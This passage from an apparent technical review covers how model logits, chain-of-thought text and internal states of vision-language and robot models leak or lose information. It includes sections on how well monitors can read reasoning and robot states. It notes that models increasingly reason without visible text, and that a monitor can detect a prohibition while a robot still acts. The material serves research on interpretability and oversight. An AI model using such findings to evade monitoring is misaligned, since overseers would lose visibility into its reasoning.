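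| Yes/no trajectory (about 80 numbers) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| Only the 20 highest logits per query | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.58 |

The top two logits carry some information about noise, because the models switch from yes to no as the picture gets worse. On CLEVR, predicting noise from these logits reduced the baseline error by less than a quarter in all three models, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy of the predictions as high. The two logits revealed almost nothing about the object's colour, and the probes for an unmentioned person scored exactly at chance.

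Adding a few more logits recovers much of the missing information. Including other spellings, such as "YES" and "No", brings the total to 10 to 13 logits, which cut the noise error for Qwen from 0.78 to 0.10. With 2L logits, probes for the target's colour came within 0.03 of the best hidden layer in every model. With ten to thirteen times as many logits as layers, probes detected the unmentioned person with 0.90 to 0.92 accuracy, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 from hidden states.

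The colour scores may overstate leakage from the image, because the question often names the colour. A probe that predicts "blue" after a question about a blue cylinder may have recovered the colour from the question rather than the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately. Probes predicted mentioned attributes better, but they also predicted unmentioned ones above chance from the logits for the yes/no spellings, and with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers. The question always names the shape, so the near-perfect shape scores are weak evidence of leakage from the image.

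A linear probe also cannot recover everything from the hidden states, which Fedzechkina and colleagues call an "oracle" for the scene. For two of the four kinds of background attribute, a probe on the best layer scored only 0.56 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.50.

How final logits compare with tuned-lens trajectories depends on the probe. With linear probes, 2L final logits gave better colour predictions than trajectories of the same size (0.75 to 0.85, against 0.62 to 0.68) and nearly equal predictions of the object's size. They were also better for detecting the unmentioned person in two of the three models. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also probed the trajectories with a small convolutional network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring layers. It detected the person with an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for linear probes on the logits. Their conclusion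 that logits leak less than trajectories about the rest of the scene therefore depends largely on the convolutional network's results.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can see a trajectory, but many commercial APIs return the 20 highest-scoring tokens. To simulate such an API, the researchers hid all other logits and filled the gaps with the lowest visible score. Probes then identified the target's colour with a best accuracy of 0.36 to 0.56, depending on the model, compared with 0.12 by guessing. The unmentioned person was much harder to detect, at 0.58 to 0.62. An attacker would also need pictures with known contents to train the probe. About 100 queries were enough to beat chance on the two tasks the researchers checked, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000.

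Fedzechkina and colleagues add that an attacker who sees only the chosen words could recover the same information by querying the model repeatedly. This would be slow, since many of the useful tokens are so unlikely that measuring their probabilities would take a huge number of samples. Distillation, in which engineers train one model to match another's logits, could pass the information on more directly. If the logits encode attributes unrelated to the answer, the new model may learn those associations too.

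### Facts that answers leave out

A model may also encode facts that its answers omit. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to hidden states and outputs. They start from a question, a set of plausible answers and a score for each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

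A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The study tested three external scores. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the option "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and the answer.

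One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Generation probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly (K = 3/8), P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

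The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, P(True) was the best external score, and the probe gave a higher K. The average relative gap was 40%, which would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

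For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the practical value of the hidden knowledge. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates.

How much the gap shows about the model depends on how the probe was trained. The researchers kept test questions out of its training data so that it could not memorise the facts in the test, and drew the wrong answers from the model's own output so that it could not succeed by spotting implausible ones. The information about particular facts must therefore have come from the model or from the wording of the questions and answers. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the three external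 scores were not trained. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score that beats every possible external one. A probe trained on the logits would count as external, and the full logits contain everything in the final hidden state. So the 40% gap is between a trained probe and three untrained scores, and does not show that the outputs lack the information.

The wording of the answers could also help the probe. In the Volvo example, a rule that favours any answer sharing a word with the question would get all eight pairs right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that this kind of shortcut is a problem when models generate answers. A baseline using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat probes on hidden states when the researchers transferred both to new data. The same baseline would be a useful check on the 40%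 figure.

That paper also has a simpler explanation for many cases in which a model appears to hide what it encodes. In a controlled test where models judged whether answers were valid, the margin between the YES and NO logits (YES minus NO) ranked valid answers above invalid ones with scores of 0.887 to 0.980, without any training. A probe improved the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' verdicts were often wrong because the threshold between YES and NO was in the wrong place, and adjusting it fixed the problem. For instance, if valid answers get a margin of about 5 and invalid ones about 3, the model outputs YES for both, although a threshold of 4 would separate them.

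A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe also did better than P(True), which already ranks answers by the margin between the logits of two options. The difference may come from the task, since recalling who published an obscure record is unlike checking an answer in a controlled test. Surface cues may also contribute. For now, the evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for factual recall in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters than for verification in general.

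These results bear on which outputs a vendor should expose. A bare answer can omit information the model encodes, so an auditor who sees only the word ALLOW from a guard model can't tell whether its threshold is badly placed. A longer list of logits can reveal more than anyone asked for, and if the guard returns 20 token scores, a stranger with the log may learn something about a customer's documents. Returning the margin between the two permitted verdicts would be a reasonable compromise. The auditor could use it to adjust the threshold, and in Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiments the logits for "yes" and "no" revealed very little about the rest of the picture.

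### Reasoning text as an export

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is an export because monitors and sometimes users read it, and it is also the model's working memory because later tokens depend on it. In the invoice chain, the reasoning might show why the payment agent chose a particular account, which the tool call alone would not.

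However, a model does not have to write down every step. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One cause may be better pretraining. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text more accurately after pretraining also reason better without written steps. Even so, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It also finds that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has grown about half as fast as the length of software tasks they can complete with it.

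Even when a model writes its reasoning down, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five open reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. They deleted steps from a correct solution and had the model complete the answer from the remaining text. The shortened solution passed if at least four of five attempts were correct and the remaining text was reasonably probable for that model. The probability condition rules out solutions that just state the answer.

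A chain with p steps has 2^p possible shortened versions, far too many to test. The researchers therefore tried removing steps one at a time, in an order set by one of three methods:

- The activation-based method used gradients inside the model to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones.
- The text-based method asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to read the steps and rank them.
- The random method shuffled them.

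On average, the activation-based method cut the reasoning to between 18% and 31% of its steps, the random method to between 22% and 33%, and Gemini's ranking to between 31% and 43%. Most of the written steps were therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer. The figures are only limited evidence that looking inside the model helps, because the activation-based method usually did better than random order by just two to four percentage points, and did worse for one model on one set of problems. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten comparisons.

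Probes provide the stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each reasoning step and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict whether the step was important or removable. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini reading the same text and 50% for guessing. Because a transformer attends only to earlier tokens, the probe's input did not depend on anything the model wrote afterwards. When the researchers gave the model each step without the preceding reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell by 10% to 20%.

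The comparison was uneven in some of the same ways as the one on hidden knowledge. The probe learned from labelled examples, while Gemini had only instructions. Classifiers trained on representations of the text did better than Gemini but worse than the probe. The labels also came from the activation-based method, which could favour a probe on activations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with other labels. They also left out steps of intermediate status, which probably made the task easier for every method.

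Any information about importance in the activations must also have been in the text, since the model computed the activations from the prompt and the written steps. Nikankin and colleagues also had each model read solutions written by the others, and trained probes on the reading model's activations. These probes predicted which steps mattered about as accurately as probes on the model that wrote the solution. The reading models saw only the text, so it must have contained the information in a form that Gemini failed to use.

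An auditor who has the reasoning text but cannot access the model that wrote it could therefore run the text through an open model and probe that model instead. The auditor would still need labelled steps to train the probe, and the evidence for this method so far covers only correct solutions to mathematics problems.

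## Frozen backbones that feed robot controllers

In many robots, a vision-language model passes hidden states, not readable text, directly to a motor controller. To find out whether the model detected a hot pan beside a mug, a person can examine only those states and the robot arm's movements.

The combined system is a vision-language-action model (VLA). It takes camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and often the positions of the robot's joints. Its backbone is a pretrained vision-language model. Its action module, which many papers call an action expert, is a smaller network that turns the backbone's states into a short sequence of movement commands. Many action modules start from random numbers and refine them into commands over several passes. MolmoBot, a research model trained in simulation, runs its backbone once and its action module ten times for each sequence.

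Attention connects the backbone to the action module. In MolmoBot, each of the action module's 36 blocks attends to the hidden states of one backbone layer. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the action module reads the keys and values of all 18 backbone layers. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, half of the action module's 32 layers attend to the backbone, and only every fourth layer attends to the words of the instruction (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). The exported representation can therefore be anything from one layer's states to a full KV cache.

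### Two meanings of "frozen"

Robotics papers use "frozen" in two senses. In the first, engineers keep the backbone's weights fixed while they train the action module. In the second, researchers study a finished robot policy without changing it, although its developers may have trained every part of it on robot data.

An auditor needs to know whether the backbone stayed fixed during training. If it did, the robot contains an exact copy of the public model, and anything the auditor learns about one applies to the other. If it was fine-tuned, those findings may not apply. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model for robot control in two ways. When they mixed in ordinary image-and-text data, the model kept nearly all of its scores on tests of image understanding. When they used only robot actions, it could no longer produce valid text, and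 its success rate in randomised scenes was 10.7%, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on mixed data. The original backbone's ability to describe a hazard is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned copy still represents it.

### Replacing what the backbone hands over

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* shows which of the many links between backbone and action module affect the movement. It covers MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, whose developers had all fine-tuned the backbones on robot data. The method, interface patching, applies activation patching at the boundary between the two parts:

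1. Show the policy a table where an apple lies to the left of a banana, and tell it to pick up the apple. Record the planned path of the gripper, τ_orig.
2. Run it on the same scene with the instruction to pick up the banana. Record this path, τ_ref, and save what the backbone supplied at each link.
3. Repeat the first run, but at one link give the action module the saved states from the second run. Leave the backbone's own computation and all other links alone. Record the new path, τ_patch.
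4. Calculate how far the path has shifted towards the banana.

The action module starts from the same random numbers each time, so any difference comes from the patch. The shift is

E = (τ_patch − τ_orig) · (τ_ref − τ_orig) ÷ |τ_ref − τ_orig|²

where each τ is a list of positions along the path and the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the banana's direction and 1 if the arm follows the banana path completely. If the two paths end 30 centimetres apart and the patch moves every point halfway across, E is 0.5. A movement at right angles to that line would not count, so the researchers also measured total displacement and found the same peaks.

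They made 144,768 patches in 26 scenes. In MolmoBot, patching layer 24 alone gave an E of more than 0.5, and patching it with the layer on either side gave nearly 0.7. In π0.5, the best single layer reached over 0.35 and the best group of three reached over 0.7. In MolmoAct2, the best single layer reached nearly 0.3 and the best group of three reached over 0.4. Most other layers had little effect on their own. Patching all the links except the strongest also shifted the path, so the remaining links still matter somewhat in combination.

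To check whether the narrow band was enough for complete tasks, the researchers trained versions of MolmoBot with only a few links. They tested each version on the same 3,000 simulated episodes.

| Links kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Full robot training | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Full robot training | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | Released model plus 50,000 steps | 45.1% |
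| Layer 24 | Released model plus 50,000 steps | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Released model plus 50,000 steps | 17.8% |

The fair comparison for layer 12 is layer 24's 44.5%, since both versions had the same short adaptation period. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because on two of the three tasks an episode counts as a success if the object reaches its goal at any moment, even if the robot then moves it away.

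The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real arm. The version restricted to layers 14 to 16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original, a difference well within chance. Its successful trials took a median of 26.5 seconds instead of 34.9. It needed only 5% less computation, so the two policies probably move differently even though they succeed about equally often.

A narrow band of layers gives an inspector fewer states to examine. But the restricted MolmoBot also stops its backbone at layer 25, because nothing uses the later layers. If those layers would have represented a hazard, the robot no longer computes that representation anywhere.

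### Locations in unexpected places

The same study tested what kind of information passes through the band. Suppose the original run has the apple on the left and asks for the apple. The donor run swaps the two fruits and asks for the banana, so the arm reaches left in both runs. If a patch transferred only the identity of the requested object, the arm would reach right, towards the banana. If it transferred only the layout, the arm would also reach right, because the apple is on the right in the donor scene. If it transferred the target's location, the arm would still reach left.

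The arm still went left. In all three models, E stayed within 0.022 of zero at every link. This result alone does not rule out an action module that combines identity and layout, because a patch at a link replaces both together and the arm would go left in that case too. The researchers therefore patched smaller groups of tokens inside the backbone at the same depths. E stayed within 0.05 of zero when the target's location was the same in both runs, and reached 0.42 to 0.88 when it differed.

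Earlier in the backbone, the information is still separate: image tokens carry the layout, and the noun in the instruction carries the choice of object. Patching "banana" into an early layer can send the arm to wherever the banana is in the current scene. In later layers, the target's location appears at text positions whose words have nothing to do with location. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens preserves 89% of the effect of patching the whole text. These tokens are the noun, the full stop after the task, the word "The" that follows it, and the "the" in "the current state of the robot". In π0.5, image tokens carry the location too, because they can attend to the instruction. Examining only the tokens with relevant meanings would therefore miss much of what steers the arm.

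All these patches used the first moment of an episode, 13 pairs of household objects and two possible locations. The restricted policies' success on whole tasks suggests that the same band is also used for grasping and placing. However, neither experiment could detect a hazard signal that doesn't change the arm's target. For example, the backbone's states might encode that a pan is hot, but E would be zero if the arm still reached for the pan.

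### Which layer to export

MolmoBot's key layer is about two-thirds of the way through its backbone. Two other studies appear to reach conflicting conclusions about the best depth, which is the final layer in one and the early layers in the other.

The first, AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-M0* (2026), attached an action module to Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that vary the camera, lighting, instruction and other conditions. The success rate was 71.0% with features from the final layer, 69.0% with features from an intermediate layer, and 67.4% with features from the last 16 layers together.

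The second is the study by Fan and colleagues, who built NEO-VLA on a 40-layer backbone with no separate vision encoder. Small patches of the image enter the first layer directly, alongside the words. The researchers varied which layers the action module could use and tested each variant on 2,000 episodes of LIBERO, the unmodified version of the same benchmark.

| Layers that the action module reads | Backbone frozen | Backbone fine-tuned |
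|---|---|---|
| First 28 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| 28 spread across all 40 | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| Last 28 | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| First 14 | 93.6% | not tested |
| Last 14 | 89.6% | not tested |

The versions that read only the first layers also discard the rest of the backbone, which changes the amount of computation. The cleanest comparison is between the version that reads 28 spread-out layers and the one that reads the last 28, because both keep all 40 layers. The spread-out version, which has access to early layers, scored 4.2 points higher with a frozen backbone and 2.8 points higher with a fine-tuned one.

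Differences in training could explain much of the disagreement. ABot-M0's backbone had already learned to predict robot actions before the researchers attached the action module and fine-tuned both together. NEO-VLA's frozen backbone had learned to predict words. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model's last layer specialises in its training task. This would explain both results, since the last layer of ABot-M0's backbone would have specialised in something close to control.

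The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. *ABot-M0* tested no early layer on its own, and its intermediate layer was about 70% of the way through the backbone, close to the depth of MolmoBot's best layer. The final layer scored higher overall, but the intermediate layer did better under changes to language, lighting and image noise. Most of the overall gap came from changes to the robot, where the intermediate layer scored 49.9% and the final layer 63.7%.

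Early visual features don't always help a robot controller. Fan and colleagues connected part of an action module directly to the middle of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder. With the backbone frozen, this lowered success from 79.5% to 64.9%. After full fine-tuning, the system scored 90.9% with the connection and 90.8% without it. The encoder's features presumably contained plenty of detail about the scene, but in a form the action module could not use until the rest of the system had adapted. The NEO-VLA results may therefore depend as much on how its backbone learned to process images as on the choice of layer.

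Both studies chose layers by task success. A layer that is good for locating a mug may be poor for recognising that the mug contains bleach, and an engineer who follows these results would have no warning of that.

### Instructions that the policy encodes but does not follow

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 episodes with five VLAs and a control model that takes no language. In each VLA, a linear probe on late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. This accuracy is not very impressive, because the prompt types included an empty string and sentences beginning with "Don't", which are easy to tell apart. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. This behaviour matters more than the probe's accuracy, because it means a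 monitor could correctly detect a prohibition in the policy's states while the arm carries out the prohibited action.

The instruction matters more when the scene doesn't reveal the task. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects largely reveal what to do, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where one scene allows several goals. On the first kind of task, OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, still succeeded 96.0% of the time without an instruction, while SmolVLA, a smaller model, fell to zero. So these models usually rely more on vision than on language, but to very different degrees.

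Grant and colleagues also recorded the action module's states during one task and injected them at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before injecting the states, and the gripper went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the states encode a movement to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea such as "pick up the cup". That conclusion holds for the states they replaced, which came from the last two of the action module's 18 layers. States this close to the output probably amount to a nearly finished movement, and states from earlier layers might adapt better to a new scene.

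The override also often failed. GR00T N1.5 followed the injected task 57.0% of the time when the researchers compared commands, but only 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity. SmolVLA followed it 52.1% of the time. Injecting into SmolVLA's action module sent the arm to the wrong places, while injecting into its backbone tended to make the arm stall.

Grant and colleagues infer that the backbone holds the goal and the action module holds the coordinates. Their best evidence is that, in four of the five VLAs, editing the backbone's states at the instruction positions restored the choice of goal when no instruction was given. But the interface patches described above show that π0.5's backbone has computed the target's location before the handover. The two findings are compatible if the backbone supplies a target and the action module converts it into a path. If so, an inspector could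 learn from the handover where the arm is going, but much less about how it will get there, including what it might hit.

Wulff and Cangelosi altered the wording of instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded steps. They measured how much the change affected the accuracy of the predicted movement at each layer of the action module. In GR00T, reversing words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects. Replacing a noun with the name of an object not in the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. This result gives no evidence that GR00T's action module distinguishes a request for a missing object from a change of wording.

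Reversing directions changed GR00T's output strongly but barely changed a standard measure of similarity between sets of internal states. A monitor that looks for unusual states could therefore miss a small change with large physical consequences. The results for π0.5 are less reliable. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a fast approximation to activation patching, and when they checked it against actual patching, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5.

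### What the previous frame adds

If a person's hand disappears behind a box, a robot would need some record of the earlier image to avoid the hand. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested whether robot policies keep and use such a record. They studied two versions of Octo, which receives the current and previous camera frames, and CronusVLA, which stores a summary of each frame. The policies were frozen in the second sense, meaning they were finished models that the researchers did not alter.

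They took 250 pairs of consecutive frames from recorded robot episodes and trained linear probes on the states that belong to the earlier frame. Write s for the content of the earlier frame and ŝ for the best linear prediction of it from the current frame. The two main measures are

A1 = R² when the probe predicts s

A4 = R² when the probe predicts s − ŝ

R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains. A1 shows whether the states contain information about the past, and A4 shows whether they contain any that the current frame doesn't already supply. A4 serves much the same purpose as conditional probing, with the current frame as the baseline.

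| Model | A1 | A4 | Reliance on the past when the current frame is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small (27 million parameters) | 0.389 | 0.019 | Rises |
| Octo-Base (93 million) | 0.362 | 0.015 | Rises |
| CronusVLA (0.5 billion) | 0.142 | −0.011 | Falls |

A4 is close to zero in all three models. For Octo-Small, the best of 81 probe versions scored 0.019. Nearly everything the probe finds is also visible in the current frame, so an inspector who looked only at A1 would wrongly conclude that the policy remembers the previous one.

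To measure how much the policy used the earlier frame, Liao and Cao replaced that frame's states with those from another episode and recorded how far the action moved. Because the action module is partly random, the action moved even when they replaced the states with identical copies, so they subtracted that shift. They then repeated the test with the current frame blacked out. In Octo-Small, the corrected shift rose from 0.356 to 0.481 at the first layer and from 0.087 to 0.141 at layer 4. At layer 6 it was about 0.04 in both conditions. Blurring or partly covering the current frame produced no significant rise. As a check, they blocked the policy's attention to the earlier frame, and the effect again dropped sharply at layer 6.

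Liao and Cao's summary, that the policy uses history only when the present fails, is stronger than their results support. Swapping the earlier frame's states changed the action even when the current frame was intact, so those states always had some influence in the early layers. Their influence increased only when the current frame was black. However, the swapped-in states came from a different scene, so the change in action with an intact frame may show that content from another scene disturbs the policy, not that the policy makes good use of its own history.

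CronusVLA showed the opposite pattern. Swapping its stored history shifted the action by 0.050 under normal conditions and by 0.036 when the current frame was black. Liao and Cao interpret this to mean that the policy uses history routinely and does not use it more in an emergency. Injected history also pulled CronusVLA's action towards the donor's, whereas in Octo it neither repaired the damage from a black frame nor helped the policy tell apart situations that look alike. A4 therefore does not distinguish the two designs, and only an intervention could reveal that they use history differently.

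These were open-loop tests. The researchers gave the policy a fixed pair of images and read the action it proposed, but no robot moved and the policy received no new image. This let them intervene at every layer under identical conditions, but the tests can't show whether a small shift in one action would eventually cause a collision or disappear after the next camera frame.

The images also limit the conclusion. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so what remains after subtracting ŝ may be mostly noise, which would make a low A4 unsurprising. Only 3 of the 250 pairs showed something naturally disappearing from view, so cases like the hand behind the box remain largely untested. Liao and Cao also acknowledge that a policy could store a more abstract record, such as progress through the task, that their probes would not detect.

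### Does a hazard reach the controller?

Very few experiments test this directly. In the closest one, *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) played about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, such as starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person, to three VLAs (GR00T N1.7, X-VLA and VLA-JEPA). Each VLA received one frame at a time with the instruction "complete the household task". The researchers recorded the states of the vision encoder, the language backbone and the action module at each frame. They then measured how unusual each state's change since the previous frame was, compared with changes in calm frames from before any harm was visible.

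In the vision encoder and the backbone, the changes became more unusual as the harm approached and peaked when it appeared, while the action module responded less. Pictures of accidents also contain a lot of sudden movement, so this pattern alone does not show that a hazard signal fades at the handover. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar motion, appearance and timing, the response in vision and language fell to about a third. Under the strictest controls, only GR00T's language states remained clearly unusual after the harm. An unusual state need not represent danger, and Vo and Phung do not treat this result as evidence that the model recognises danger.

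They also estimated where the danger was in three dimensions, rebuilt a simple version of each scene in a simulator and checked the first movement. They scored it as

R = reduction in the distance to the danger ÷ distance moved

so that 1 means straight towards the danger and −1 straight away from it. The gripper mostly moved towards the danger. The exception was X-VLA on one of the two video collections, where it moved towards, away and sideways about equally often. There was no comparison with calm frames, so the arm might have made the same movement before anything went wrong. Harm also tends to occur near the objects that a household robot handles. The result does show that visible harm did not reliably make these policies retreat.

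Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, come closer to reading a hazard from the export itself. They work with the last state of the backbone's decoder, h, which the action module takes as its input. A language model writes sentences about each object or idea in the training data, such as "bowl" or "gasoline", and rates how harmful it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers run the sentences through the VLA and take the main direction along which h varies for each concept. In use, they express h as a combination of a few of these directions and calculate

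s(h) = Σ wᵢ |zᵢ|

where wᵢ is the harm rating of concept i and zᵢ is the amount of it in h. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system shrinks the most harmful components before the action module receives them. Wen and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of attacks by more than 70% while the robots still completed ordinary tasks.

This shows that information about dangerous requests is present in the handover and that changing it can change what the robot does. It is weaker evidence about hazards that only the camera reveals. In the examples from their main test, the instruction itself mentions the danger, such as a request to put a gasoline-filled can on a lit stove, so a filter that reads the instruction might catch many of the same cases. The concepts are also coarse. One of the sentences that define "gasoline" asks the robot to move the can away from a heater for safety,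 so a score based on the presence of gasoline could penalise that request too.

Other safety systems do not use the backbone's internal states. *SafeLoop* (2026) leaves the robot policy unchanged and adds a separate predictor that estimates from the robot's sensors how likely a hazard is and can send the arm back to an earlier safe position. *HazardArena* (2026) uses a general vision-language model to judge whether a planned interaction is safe before the robot acts. Given the image, the instruction and a description of the planned interaction, Qwen3-VL-32B blocked 83.3% of unsafe cases and 13.8% of safe ones. It blocked 91.6% of unsafe cases and 25.0% of safe ones with the text alone, and 24.2% and 12.6% with the image alone. Any probe on a robot's internal states should have to outperform this kind of judge, which needs no access to the robot's model. The model blocked few unsafe cases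 from the image alone, which suggests that a hazard often depends on what the robot is about to do, so a probe that only detects dangerous objects would not be enough.

A successful task also doesn't show that the robot avoided a hazard. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes an episode in which the robot lifts a pot as instructed, but its arm passes through dangerous heat while doing so. The final state of the scene would show no sign of this.

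The methods for a more decisive test already exist. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) applies probes and activation patching to vision-language models that judge whether a request is safe, using 300 scenes that each have a safe and an unsafe image. Researchers could give a robot policy similar pairs, such as a socket with a plug beside it and the same socket with a fork. They would train one probe on the backbone layers that the action module reads and another on the remaining layers, then patch the safe scene's states into the unsafe run. If only the second probe detected the fork, the choice of which layers to export would probably explain the loss. If both probes detected it and the patch left the movement unchanged, the information would have reached the controller without affecting what it did.

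## Frozen encoders that feed chat and image models

The vision-language backbone of a robot contains an earlier handover, from an image encoder to a language model. Chat models that accept pictures usually have the same two parts, trained separately, and the language model gets information about the picture only through the encoder's output. In an image generator, a text encoder converts the user's prompt into embeddings, and another network uses them to generate the picture. In both pipelines, the encoder's vectors are available before the system produces any output, so they are an attractive place for a safety check.

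In a chat model, the encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a connector, or projector, converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token embeddings, and the language model reads them alongside the question. The connector does not receive the question, so it cannot favour the details the user is asking about.

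### Neighbours before and after the connector

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much the connector changes in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their first measure compares each image's nearest neighbours on either side of the connector. Let N_before(x, k) be the k images whose encoder vectors are closest to those of image x, and N_after(x, k) the k closest after projection. The neighbour overlap is

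R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| ÷ k

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, R is 0.67. The researchers averaged R over the images in three question-answering datasets, using k = 10, 50 and 100 neighbours: SEED-Bench, a sample of VQAv2, and VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people. Images kept roughly half their neighbours in LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6%, and only about a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL.

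They also used the vectors to search a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species. The table also lists the error from a reconstruction test on COCO photographs.

| Model | Vectors before → after the connector | Neighbour overlap (birds) | Same species in the top five, before → after | Reconstruction error (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 of length 1,024 → 576 of length 4,096 | 0.40 | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 |
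| Idefics2 | 576 of length 1,152 → 64 of length 4,096 | 0.39 | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 of length 1,280 → 144 of length 3,584 | 0.08 | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 |

Qwen lost the most neighbours, yet it is the only model whose search results improved. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the image encoder together with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's connector had to fit a frozen encoder. Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours did slightly better in the search, with rank correlations of about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen and up to 0.28 for Idefics2.

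Overlap measures changes in geometry, which can occur without any loss of information. Suppose two numbers describe each picture, and pictures A, B and C are at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,2). A's nearest neighbour is C. If a connector doubles the second number, C moves to (0,4) and A's nearest neighbour becomes B. The overlap for A at k = 1 is zero, yet halving the second number restores the original positions exactly.

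Something similar seems to happen in models that take speech as input. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that a standard measure of geometric similarity fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at Qwen2-Audio's projector, a single linear map. After the projector, probes for tone of voice and similar features still scored close to their best result in the encoder.

### Can the original features be rebuilt?

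The second measure in *Lost in Embeddings* looks for loss in particular parts of a picture. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a network f to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. If v is the full set of encoder vectors, C(v) the connector's output and v_ij the vector for the patch in row i and column j, the loss at that patch is

L_ij = ‖v_ij − f(C(v))_ij‖²

VizWiz is useful because it marks the region of each photograph that contains the answer. In one example, the question was "What is the fifth number?" and LLaVA wrongly answered "18". The fifth number was an 8, and several of the patches showing it were among the ten worst reconstructed in the picture.

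Across the dataset, LLaVA was less accurate when loss in the answer region was high, and more accurate when loss elsewhere was high. Idefics2 was less accurate with high loss anywhere, and Qwen showed no clear relationship. The abstract says that areas of high loss "reliably predict" where models struggle, which is too strong for a correlation that appears in two of three models. An image's loss was also only weakly related to the quality of its caption on COCO, with rank correlations of −0.08 for LLaVA, −0.21 for Idefics2 and zero for Qwen.

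Difficult pictures might explain part of the correlation, since small or blurred text is probably hard both to reconstruct and to read. But LLaVA's accuracy rises as loss outside the answer region increases, whereas it should fall if whole pictures were harder.

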